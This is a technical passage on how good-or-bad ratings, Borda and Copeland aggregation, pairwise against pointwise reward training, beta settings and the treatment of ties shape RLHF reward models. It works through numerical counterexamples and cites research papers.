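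Whether an output passes a fixed cut-off, such as approval from at least half the annotators, doesn't depend on the other outputs. But a developer who has only comparisons can't apply the cut-off, because a tie between two outputs could mean that the annotator liked both or neither.

### Copeland's rule, majority labels and Nash learning

Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins, is one of several methods that usually produce a different ranking from Borda's rule but produce the same one here. If A(x) is greater than A(y), then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has more wins. If the two rates are equal, x and y beat the same outputs. Copeland's rule therefore ranks outputs in the same order as approval voting. In the example table, K wins three contests, L two, M one and N none.

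Training on majority-vote labels, which applies Copeland's rule, therefore produces the same order. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) recommend such labels in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* because ordinary pairwise training can fail to rank first an output that beats every other by majority. On complete good-or-bad ratings, ordinary pairwise training already ranks such an output first. Switching to majority labels would keep the same order but discard the sizes of the majorities. For example, K's win rates of 0.6 against L and 0.8 against N would both become 1.

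Ranked pairs, which picked a different winner from Borda's rule in the example from Conitzer and colleagues, also ranks outputs in the approval order. It departs from the majority results only when they form a cycle, which never happens here.

Nash learning from human feedback uses comparisons directly, without first reducing them to a reward. It looks for a policy (a probability distribution over outputs) that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with a finite set of outputs and no penalty for drift, if one output beats every other by majority, the solution puts all its probability on that output. When majorities form a cycle, the solution spreads its probability over several outputs.

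With good-or-bad ratings the solution is easy to work out. Let A(π) be the average approval rate of the outputs that policy π produces. If one output comes from π and another from a rival policy π′, the formula for P(x, y) gives π an expected win rate of

½ + (A(π) − A(π′))/2

The toughest rival always produces the most-approved output, whatever π does. The best π therefore maximises its own approval rate by always producing that output too. If several outputs tie for the highest approval rate, any mixture of them is equally good. In the example, Nash learning would always produce K.

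### Why duplicates can't change the order

Borda's rule has a well-known weakness when some options are near-copies of others, and Halpern and colleagues report that pairwise training has the same weakness. The problem arises naturally with language models, which often word the same answer in several ways. The number of versions in a candidate set may depend more on how the developer sampled outputs than on what anyone prefers.

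The earlier three-colour example shows the weakness. Adding green lifts red above blue because all five people rank green immediately below red, as they might rank a slightly worse rewording of the same answer.

This can't happen with good-or-bad ratings. Compare x and y by how well each does against some third output z. The difference between their win rates is

P(x, z) − P(y, z) = (A(x) − A(y))/2

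The approval rate of z cancels out, so comparison with any rival, whether a copy or something new, gives whichever of x and y has more approvals the same advantage over the other. In the colours example, red gains on blue because two people rank green below red but above blue, which requires three levels of preference rather than the two that good-or-bad ratings allow.

Suppose someone adds ten exact copies of N to the example table, each with an approval rate of 0.2. The Borda scores change as follows:

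| Borda score | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four outputs | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| With ten copies of N added | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

All four scores rise because the average alternative is now worse, but the order is the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a stricter standard, under which adding a near-copy should barely change the rewards of the other outputs. Complete good-or-bad ratings guarantee only that the order of those outputs stays the same. A near-copy may also get a different label from the original if the two fall on opposite sides of an annotator's threshold. This would affect the near-copy's own rank but not the order of the others.

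Because of the same cancellation, the way developers choose alternatives doesn't affect the ranking, provided that every output faces the same distribution of alternatives. Oversampling long answers, for example, changes only the average approval rate in the formula. This assumes that the labels stay fixed. If annotators raise their standards after reading a better answer, adding that answer to the slate can change both the approval rates and the ranking.

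### The conditions

The identity relies on four conditions:

- Every annotator rates every output. Otherwise A(x) and A(y) may be averages over different people, while P(x, y) can use only the annotators who rated both.
- Each output in a tie gets half a win. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* proves that the margin between two options equals the difference in their approvals even if ties count for nothing, since a tie adds the same amount to both sides. But the Bradley–Terry model fits shares of wins, and discarding ties changes those shares.
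- Annotators always choose an output they approve over one they reject.
- Preferences have only two levels, so an annotator has no favourite among the outputs they approve, or among those they reject.

If a developer computes the comparisons from the ratings, the last two conditions hold automatically, since the comparisons are made without errors or bias toward any output. If annotators make the comparisons in a separate task, both conditions become assumptions about the annotators, and the ratings and comparisons can produce different rankings.

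The link from Borda scores to rewards also depends on balanced sampling of pairs, and may fail without it even if the ratings are perfect. Suppose that four outputs have approval rates of 85%, 80%, 45% and 5%, and that the developer compares only three of the six possible pairs to save money. Counting ties as half a win, the 85% output beats the 45% output 70% of the time, the 45% output beats the 5% output 70% of the time, and the 80% output beats the 5% output 87.5% of the time.

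A win rate of 70% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, and two such gaps place the 85% output about 1.69 above the bottom one. The 80% output's win rate of 87.5% against the bottom one corresponds to a gap of 1.95, so pairwise training gives it a higher reward than the 85% output. Comparing all six pairs equally often would correct the order.

Using only one annotator for each pair causes a different problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that ordinary pairwise training then gives the top rank to any output that wins all its recorded comparisons, but each comparison records only one person's preference, which may differ from the majority's. If Annotator 4 happened to judge K against N, N would win the recorded comparison even though four of the five annotators prefer K.

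The most doubted assumption is that voters have two-valued preferences. A reviewer of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* questions it, citing Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who ask what approval means. In the reviewer's example, five voters grade two candidates. One candidate wins if approval means "at least acceptable", and the other wins if it means "at least good".

The meaning of a 0 can be just as uncertain. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* offers two readings of an approval ballot. If the unapproved options are treated as tied, the paper's rating method always agrees with the approval count. If the voter is taken to have expressed no view about how they compare, the method can produce a different order. The paper considers the first reading reasonable when voters know all the options well. That is a fair description of a paid annotator who has read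 every output on the slate, but not of a user who saw one reply and left no heart.

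## Can the rewards differ when the rankings agree?

Two reward models can rank outputs in the same order but leave very different gaps between their rewards. Suppose every annotator rates three outputs, T, U and V, and their approval rates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Pointwise training with cross-entropy gives each output a reward equal to the log-odds of its approval rate, which is 2.20 for T, 0 for U and −2.20 for V.

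For pairwise training with half credit for ties, what counts is the share of comparisons each output wins. T beats U 70% of the time and V 90% of the time, and U beats V 70% of the time. Rewards are fixed only up to a constant, so we can set U's to 0. By symmetry T and V then get r and −r. The fitted model must predict T's total wins correctly, so

σ(r) + σ(2r) = 0.7 + 0.9

which gives r ≈ 0.97. T leads U by 2.20 under one method and by 0.97 under the other.

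The pairwise gap is smaller because of ties. A Bradley–Terry gap of 2.20 would mean T wins 90% of its comparisons with U. But with these approval rates, between 40% and 60% of annotators must give T and U the same label, and each tie moves T's share of wins towards one half.

The compression is also uneven. If a developer compares only two outputs, whose approval rates differ by d, the pairwise reward gap is log((1 + d)/(1 − d)), which depends only on d. A difference of ten percentage points therefore always gives a gap of 0.20. In pointwise training, the gap is 0.40 between approval rates of 45% and 55%, but 2.50 between 89% and 99%.

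### What the gaps do to the language model

Policy training exponentiates these gaps. With β = 1, the probability of T relative to U rises by a factor of exp(2.20) ≈ 9 under the pointwise rewards and about 2.6 under the pairwise ones. If the original model writes the three outputs equally often, training on the pointwise rewards produces a model that writes T 89% of the time, U 10% and V 1%. Training on the pairwise rewards produces 66%, 25% and 9%. The average approval rate rises from 50% to 85% with the pointwise rewards and to 73% with the pairwise ones.

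The gaps between rewards don't matter if the developer samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N. With four samples from the original model, T is chosen whenever it appears, which happens 80% of the time under either set of rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues from this kind of use that a reward model only needs to get the order right, which is true for best-of-N but not for the policy formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) mentions a "soft" version of best-of-N that weights the sampled outputs by their exponentiated rewards instead of always taking the top one, so the gaps matter again.

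### Can a different beta undo the difference?

Changing β can sometimes cancel the effect of the difference in rewards completely. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the drift penalty by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. In the notation used here, halving every reward and doubling β also leaves it unchanged. The pointwise rewards for T, U and V are 2.26 times the pairwise ones, so pairwise training with β = 2.26 produces the same language model as pointwise training with β = 1.

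That works only because the three approval rates are symmetric around one half. Add a fourth output, S, which 99% of annotators approve, and refit:

| Gap | Pointwise | Pairwise | β that would make the pairwise gap match |
|---|---|---|---|
| S over T | 2.40 | 0.23 | 10.4 |
| T over U | 2.20 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| U over V | 2.20 | 1.09 | 2.0 |

No single β fits all three rows. At β = 2.26 the pairwise rewards reproduce T's advantage over U, but S gains on T by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 11 under the pointwise rewards. Developers also normally use one β for every prompt, even though approval rates will bunch near the top on some prompts and spread out on others.

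*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a family of order-preserving changes to the reward, the best policies converge as the drift penalty goes to zero. In the three-output example, T gets more than 99.9% of the probability at β = 10, whichever rewards the developer uses. But developers need the penalty because reward models make mistakes, which a language model learns to exploit when the penalty is weak.

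There is some experimental evidence that the shape of the rewards matters at practical settings of β. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards and on a curved, order-preserving transformation of them, trying a range of penalties for each. The transformed rewards gave more improvement for the same amount of drift, a gain that retuning β alone did not achieve.

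### Is one scale better than another?

Wang and colleagues chose their transformation so that the trained language model would write outputs as the original model would, given that the output is good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each output's original probability by its probability of being good. If "good" means that a randomly chosen annotator approves, the multiplier is A(x), and with β = 1 the reward that produces it is log A(x). A developer can compute this reward from a pointwise reward model as log σ(r).

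Four defensible rewards for the same ratings then give four different results at β = 1:

| Reward | T | U | V | T gains on U by | T gains on V by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of approval (pointwise, cross-entropy) | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 | 9 | 81 |
| Bradley–Terry, half-credit ties | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Log of approval rate | −0.11 | −0.69 | −2.30 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Approval rate (pointwise, squared error) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

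The case against raw log-odds is strongest when preference rates are close to 100%. Wang and colleagues consider two outputs that people prefer to some reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. The log-odds scale makes the second about ten times as attractive, although a reader would hardly notice the difference and a reward model probably can't detect it. Approval rates have the same problem. An output that 99% of people approve has a 37% chance of receiving no rejections in 100 ratings, so 100 ratings often can't distinguish it from one that 99.9% approve.

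With the log-approval reward, the better of those two outputs gains by a factor of only 1.01. Half-credit pairwise training gives a similar factor, about 1.02, if the developer compares just that pair. But for outputs that 0.1% and 1% of annotators approve, pairwise training again gives 1.02, while the log-approval reward gives 10. A developer who mainly wants to stop a model from writing its worst outputs therefore has some reason to prefer the log-approval reward.

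Small gaps, like the 0.23 between S and T, may also be harder to learn. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that a target reward with large margins is easier to learn from comparisons.

### Why the pairwise gap depends on what else was sampled

In pairwise training, changing the other candidates can alter T's lead over U. Suppose the developer's sample contains ten outputs: one T, one U and eight copies of V. The approval rates and the order stay the same, but the reward gap between T and U grows from 0.97 to about 1.21. At β = 1, T now gains on U by a factor of 3.4 instead of 2.6.

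This happens because no three rewards can reproduce all three win rates. The reward gaps that fit T against U and U against V, at 70% each, add up to 1.69, but the direct comparison of T with V, at 90%, requires a gap of 2.20. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fits a set of win rates exactly only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero. Here the sum differs from zero by about 0.5, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that gives the most weight to the most frequent comparisons.

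T and U should be 0.85 apart based on their direct comparison alone, but 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 apart based on how each does against V. Adding copies of V to the sample moves the gap towards 1.35, while adding copies of T or U moves it towards 0.85. No number of copies brings it near the pointwise gap of 2.20.

Real comparisons don't fit a single scale either. Xing examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models, and found loops of comparisons that failed to cancel by more than sampling noise would explain. Xing attributes this to people attending more closely to some comparisons than to others, but half-credit ties produce the same effect even when every annotator is perfectly attentive.

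Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a correction in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They weight each output by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and multiply each comparison's penalty by the weights of both outputs. Eight copies of V would then share the weight of one. If T, U and V each represented an equal share of the space, the gap between T and U would return to 0.97.

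Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted version on descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, with a language model playing three types of annotator. Adding near-copies to the data moved the highest average reward from romance to art under standard training, but barely changed the rewards under the weighted version. They built the example to show the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The correction needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and as Halpern and colleagues point out, the result depends on which measure the developer picks.

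### What comparisons leave out about a prompt

Suppose two prompts have two outputs each. Annotators approve the outputs at rates of 0.9 and 0.7 on the first prompt, and 0.3 and 0.1 on the second. The better output wins 60% of the half-credit comparisons on both prompts, so the pairwise data are identical and pairwise training gives the same reward gap of 0.41. Pointwise training gives rewards of 2.20 and 0.85 on the first prompt, and −0.85 and −2.20 on the second.

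Comparisons leave out the general level of approval for each prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, raising every reward for a prompt by the same amount changes no predicted comparison. A trained reward model still gives each prompt's outputs some overall level, but the training never corrected that level, so a developer shouldn't treat it as meaningful.

For standard policy training this is harmless, because a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards drops out of the policy formula. (It can add noise if the training procedure estimates progress from single responses without subtracting a baseline.)

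The difference matters for some uses of the rewards. A developer can't apply a fixed cut-off such as 50% approval to pairwise rewards, or use them to find the prompts a model handles worst. Nonlinear transformations are also a problem, because their effect depends on the rewards' absolute values. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a reference reward for each prompt before applying their transformation. For harmlessness they used the reward of a stock refusal, and for helpfulness an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original model's rewards on that prompt.

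A pointwise model has to learn which prompts tend to get approved answers, which could help or hurt generalisation. It could help the model recognise a new prompt on which every candidate is poor. But the model could also use much of its limited capacity to tell easy prompts from hard ones, when the policy formula uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt. A pairwise model can ignore the overall level of each prompt and learn just those differences.

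Developers can use comparisons and still recover levels if they also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* finds no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. With good-or-bad ratings, comparisons across prompts require no new ratings if the same annotators rated both prompts. If ties count as half a win, the weaker output on the first prompt above, at 0.7, would have a 70% win rate against the stronger output on the second, at 0.3. Such comparisons put both prompts on one scale, with only a single constant left undetermined.

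### When a reward model can't give each output its own score

So far, the rewards have differed in size but not in order. In a real reward model, the order can differ too, because all the rewards come from shared parameters.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example. It represents three outputs by the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is each output's number times a constant. The reward can only rise or fall as the number increases, so the middle output can never come first or last, and the model can express only two of the six possible strict rankings.

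A restriction of this kind can make pointwise and pairwise training disagree even on complete ratings. In another constructed example, outputs S, T and U have approval rates of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5 and sit at 2, 1 and 0 on such a line, so T's reward must be exactly halfway between those of S and U. A fourth output, R, has an approval rate of 0.85 and a reward that can be set independently. The log-odds of S, T and U are 4.60, 2.20 and 0, which are almost evenly spaced, so pointwise training can fit them closely. It gives T a reward of about 2.23 and R 1.73. Without the restriction, pairwise training would put T much closer to S than to U. With T held halfway, the best pairwise fit places R above T by 0.11, although more annotators approve T.

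The proof fails here because it requires the fitted model to match every output's average win rate, and a model with shared parameters can match only certain combinations of win rates. Pairwise training would do better with other ratings. For example, if the three outputs on the line had rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and R had 0.72, pairwise training would correctly rank R above the middle output and pointwise training would not.

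A restricted model can even rank two outputs in the opposite order from every annotator. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They constructed three pairs of nearly identical outputs and two groups of annotators who disagree about every comparison except one, in which everybody prefers c′ to its near-twin c. The disputed comparisons involve outputs with very different features, so they largely determine the weights. The features of c and c′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the fitted model ranks c higher. Ge and colleagues prove that such examples exist for a broad class of convex penalties, including the Bradley–Terry one.

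Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the failure persists even with more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They describe the model as having a limited capacity to separate outputs, which it uses on comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

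Changing the data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that weighted-sum rewards respect unanimity if at least two annotators differ and the comparisons all have the same length and cover all directions in feature space evenly. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the penalty, but covering every direction may require new data.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each output's weighted sum, and look for the smallest corrections that restore the unanimous and majority rankings. New outputs have no such corrections, so a second version of the method also penalises mistakes made by the weighted sum alone. They tested the method on data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. A Bradley–Terry model with 768 features reversed 17.5% of the unanimous and majority preferences they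 tried to preserve, while their method reversed 1.4%.

The first figure overstates the harm caused by the restriction, because even an unrestricted Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by Borda's rule and so contradicts some majority preferences. But an unrestricted model never contradicts a unanimous preference, while the restricted model did so for 2.2% of unanimous pairs and the new method for 0.4%. These figures also come from the preferences used to fit the models, so they provide little evidence about new outputs.

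None of these three papers studies good-or-bad ratings with half-credit ties, and all three keep the reward model's features fixed during training. Developers often train the features too, which gives the model far more freedom. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

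## What happens when equally rated pairs are discarded?

Discarding equally rated pairs can cause pairwise training to give one output a higher reward than another that more annotators approve. This can happen even when every annotator rates every output and the reward model can give each output any score. Giving each output half credit for a tie prevents this, but many developers discard ties.

### Why pipelines drop ties

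The basic Bradley–Terry penalty requires a winner, so the simplest way to handle a tie is to delete the pair. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar responses before training. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a pipeline that grades answers to legal questions, compares them in pairs and discards the ties, which leaves 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

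Other developers don't let annotators declare a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) made annotators say which of two responses was better, so that they couldn't stay neutral. It averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair, rounded the result, and excluded the 22% of pairs that came out at zero. A pair can score zero even when every annotator has a preference. If two annotators slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero. The dataset's successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), includes pairs that score zero in its public release but doesn't use them to train reward models.

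The amount of data lost depends on the question raters are asked. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, asked people to compare 2,205 pairs of responses on five criteria and allowed ties. Ties made up 13.8% of judgments about overall quality, 72.4% about truthfulness and 94.6% about safety. On Chatbot Arena, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, rising to 21.1% when the models are closely matched.

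Good-or-bad ratings produce many ties, where an annotator gives both outputs the same label. If annotators approve outputs x and y at rates A(x) and A(y), the share who rate them equally is at least |A(x) + A(y) − 1|. If 90% of annotators approve each output, at least 80% rate the two equally. As a language model improves and annotators approve more of its outputs, a pipeline that discards ties deletes more of its comparisons.

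A tie doesn't favour either output, but it is evidence that the gap between them is small. Giving each output half credit for a tie adds a penalty that is lowest when their rewards are equal, which pulls the rewards together. Discarding equally rated pairs removes this pull, so nothing offsets the comparisons that push the rewards apart.

### A counterexample

In this constructed example, 15 annotators rate three outputs, x, y and z:

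| Annotators | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Approvals | 10 | 9 | 5 |

Approval voting ranks x first, y second and z third. Half-credit Borda scoring gives the same order, with 18 points for x, 16.5 for y and 10.5 for z.

Now discard the ties. The six annotators who approve only x prefer it to y, and the five who approve y and z prefer y to x, so x beats y by 6 to 5. The same reasoning gives the other two results:

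| Pair | Wins | Ties discarded | Win rate with ties discarded | Win rate with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | 6–5 | 4 | 55% | 53% |
| x against z | 10–5 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| y against z | 4–0 | 11 | 100% | 63% |

The best-fitting rewards must still predict each output's total number of wins, but the pairs no longer have equal numbers of comparisons. There are 11 between x and y, 15 between x and z, and only 4 between y and z. The equations for x and y are

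11σ(r(x) − r(y)) + 15σ(r(x) − r(z)) = 16

11σ(r(y) − r(x)) + 4σ(r(y) − r(z)) = 9

With r(z) set to 0, the solution is r(x) ≈ 1.00 and r(y) ≈ 1.16. Substituting the more exact values 0.996 and 1.161 gives 5.05 + 10.95 = 16.00 for the left side of the first equation and 5.95 + 3.05 = 9.00 for the left side of the second. The equation for z then also holds, because total wins equal total comparisons.

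So y gets a higher reward than x, although more annotators approve x and x beats y in their direct comparison. The reversal comes from the comparisons with z. Eleven of the 15 annotators give y and z the same label, and once those ties are discarded, y wins all four remaining comparisons. Since x and z never tie, all five of x's losses to z still count. The model therefore estimates that y is much stronger than z, and x's narrow 6–5 win over y doesn't outweigh that.

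The Borda theorem requires balanced pairs, so a developer might try to restore the balance by weighting the three pairs equally. Here that makes the problem worse, raising y's lead over x from 0.17 to 0.38. With equal weights the theorem applies again, but to win rates that exclude ties, and y averages 73% on those while x averages 61%. The weights make y's four wins over z count as much as the 15 comparisons between x and z.

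The remaining comparisons still contain the approval order, since wins minus losses are +6 for x, +3 for y and −9 for z. The Bradley–Terry model does not recover that order because it fits shares of wins, not margins.

### Half credit, coin flips and explicit tie models

The usual way to keep a tie is to give each response half credit, which amounts to labelling the pair 0.5. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used such labels for pairs of video-game clips when the annotator was indifferent, and OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) used them for answers to questions. In the example, half credit gives x a reward of 0.69 and y a reward of 0.55, which restores the approval order.

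Labelling each tie by a fair coin flip gives the same result on average as half credit. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that if annotators choose at random whenever they are indifferent, the fitted model's win rate for a pair converges to the share of wins plus half the share of ties. With few annotators, though, the coin flips add noise, which half credit avoids without extra work. In the example, a single round of flips puts y above x about 22% of the time and leaves them level another 13%. With 1,500 annotators in the same proportions, the flips would almost never reverse the order.

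A more elaborate option is a model with ties as a third outcome, such as Davidson's, which makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Chen and colleagues compare it with Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, which assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to perceive. They set both models so that evenly matched outputs tie half the time. With that setting, the example gives these rewards, with z at 0:

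| Treatment of ties | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Half credit | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Rao and Kupper | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Davidson | 1.38 | 1.10 |

Davidson's rewards are exactly twice the half-credit ones. At this setting, an output's expected points in Davidson's model are σ of half the reward gap, so the fitting equations are the same except for scale. Rao and Kupper's model also gives the correct order here, but unlike Davidson's model, it doesn't guarantee that order, because its best fit depends on wins and losses separately, not only on their difference.

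Liu, Ge and Zhu prefer an explicit model of ties because half credit shrinks the gaps between rewards. If annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model with the setting above but break ties at random, and the developer fits a plain Bradley–Terry model, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77. A gap never shrinks by more than 0.51, and the shrinkage never changes which output in a pair has the higher reward.

Neither tie model is likely to suit good-or-bad ratings. Both assume that ties become rarer as two outputs grow further apart in quality. But in the example, z has five approvals, y has nine and x has ten, yet z ties with y in 11 cases out of 15 and with x in none. The number of ties depends on which annotators approve each output, and a single parameter can't capture that.

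### When forced choices lean one way

If annotators have to pick a winner between two outputs they rate equally, they may not choose at random. Suppose that they pick the longer output with probability q, and that a share t of the comparisons between x and y are ties. If x is longer, its win rate is

½ + (A(x) − A(y))/2 + (q − ½) × t

The last term does not depend on approval. In the example, if y is the longest output and q is 0.6, y averages 18 points and x averages 17.6, so y comes first again. The same happens for any q above about 0.58.

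When nearly every output is acceptable, a much smaller bias toward longer outputs is enough to reverse a ranking. Two outputs with approval rates of 90% and 88% tie at least 78% of the time. If the second is longer, it comes out ahead when the longer output wins 52% of ties (q = 0.52). Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this, because the bias is the same in every batch.

A bias towards one position on the screen is easier to correct than a bias related to length. If the developer shows each output first in half of its comparisons, the position bias helps and hurts every output equally, and ties break evenly on average. The developer can't balance length this way, because changing an output's length changes the output itself.

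Some evidence suggests that position affects people's choices, though its effect is hard to separate from that of response quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The gap was proportionally larger among slight preferences, at 18.5% against 14.8%, as one would expect if annotators were breaking near-ties by position. But the researchers note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators instead favoured the response labelled A, choosing it 58% to 64% of the time, excluding ties, on every criterion except safety.

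Many developers now use language models as judges, and these have similar biases. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve and found that ten favoured longer responses more often than the human annotators did. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) had a model compare pairs of research papers in both orders. The verdicts were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, although the relationship was weak. Such biases matter most when a judge has to choose between two equally acceptable outputs.

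### Pairing one annotator's approval with another's rejection

Developers can also build comparisons across annotators. They pool every approval and every rejection for a prompt, draw one of each independently, and record the approved response as the winner. This suits feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, where most people rate only one response.

The chance of drawing an approval of x and a rejection of y is proportional to A(x)(1 − A(y)), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to A(y)(1 − A(x)). The odds that x wins are therefore

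[A(x) / (1 − A(x))] ÷ [A(y) / (1 − A(y))]

This is x's odds of approval divided by y's, which is the form that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Taking logarithms shows that the gap between the rewards is the difference between the two outputs' log-odds of approval. Pairwise training on these comparisons therefore gives the same reward gaps as pointwise training with cross-entropy.

In the example, x has 10 approvals and 5 rejections, y has 9 and 6, and z has 5 and 10. Pairing every approval with every rejection of a different output gives these counts:

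| Pair | Wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 60–45 | 4/3 |
| y against z | 90–30 | 3 |
| x against z | 100–25 | 4 |

The odds are consistent, since 4/3 × 3 = 4. The rewards are log 4 ≈ 1.39 for x, log 3 ≈ 1.10 for y and 0 for z. Because these rewards fit every pair exactly, they no longer depend on the number of comparisons per pair or the choice of alternatives.

Some of these comparisons misrepresent the annotators' preferences. If one annotator approves both x and y and another rejects both, pairing the first annotator's approval of x with the second's rejection of y records a win for x, although both annotators are indifferent. The reverse pairing is equally likely, so the two cancel. However, the draws must be independent. Excluding pairs that come from a single annotator makes the fit inexact and changes the odds of x against z in the example from 4 to 4.5, though the effect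 shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The method also assumes that similar people rated x and y. If stricter annotators happened to rate x, its approval rate and reward will both be lower.

The formula also explains when discarding ties is harmless. If an annotator's label for one output tells us nothing about their label for another, comparisons within one annotator's ratings have the same odds as comparisons across annotators, and dropping the ties gives the log-odds rewards. The counterexample violates this condition because everyone who approves z also approves y. (When annotators differ mainly in strictness, dropping ties can even be the better choice.)

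### What experiments with tied pairs found

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, is the most direct study of this question. It allows a comparison to have any label between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie or 0.75 for "slightly better". For each pair of responses, the average label must equal the share of the population that prefers the first response, a condition the researchers call the wisdom of the crowd.

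Suppose this share is 80%. Annotators could meet the condition by declaring a tie 40% of the time and choosing the first response 60% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. If the developer then discards the ties, the average label becomes 1 and a divided population looks unanimous. The same thing happened in the comparison between y and z in the counterexample.

Given unlimited data, any two sets of labels that meet the condition lead to the same rewards. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels have a statistical advantage over a forced choice when data is limited. They measure this advantage by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely a type of model can fit pure noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data carries over to new data.

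To test this, they took a public dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to estimate how strongly people would prefer one response in each pair. They drew labels at random from these estimates and trained two much smaller reward models on them, one based on Llama 3.2 and one on Gemma 2. The two-valued labels had the same distribution as the three-valued ones with each tie settled by a fair coin, so comparing them shows the effect of settling ties at random. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, accuracy rose from 76.7% with two values to 80.2% with three for the Llama model, and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the Gemma model. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the gains were only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

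A further experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

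Including some ties in the training data helped slightly on held-out pairs, by up to 1.2 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma, but did not consistently help on RewardBench. Several differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Training only on ties failed completely, which was inevitable because a model that gives every output the same reward fits such data perfectly.

Including ties improved the size of the rewards more than their order. Liu, Pan and colleagues also measured how well each model's predicted win rates matched the large reward model's estimates. They used a penalty that is 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. Without ties, the Gemma model scored 6.48, so its predictions were often extreme and wrong. With 25% ties, it scored 0.60.

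This test puts ties at a disadvantage in one respect, because each tie replaces a pair with a winner, whereas a developer who discards ties usually just has less data. But the ties were simulated from one reward model's scores, so a tie always meant that two responses were close on a single scale. Because no annotators disagreed, the reversal in the counterexample, which depends on who approves what, could not arise. The experiment measures whether ties make training more efficient, but it does not show how often discarding them changes the ranking when real annotators disagree.

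Chen and colleagues found a similar effect on the size of reward gaps in direct preference optimization. They built tied pairs from translations with nearly equal quality scores. A model trained without these pairs still gave one translation a much higher reward in most of them, and the reward gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2 at one setting. Training on the ties with Rao and Kupper's model reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 and kept translation quality about the same. Adding the pairs to ordinary training, with the marginally better translation labelled as a clear winner, made quality worse.

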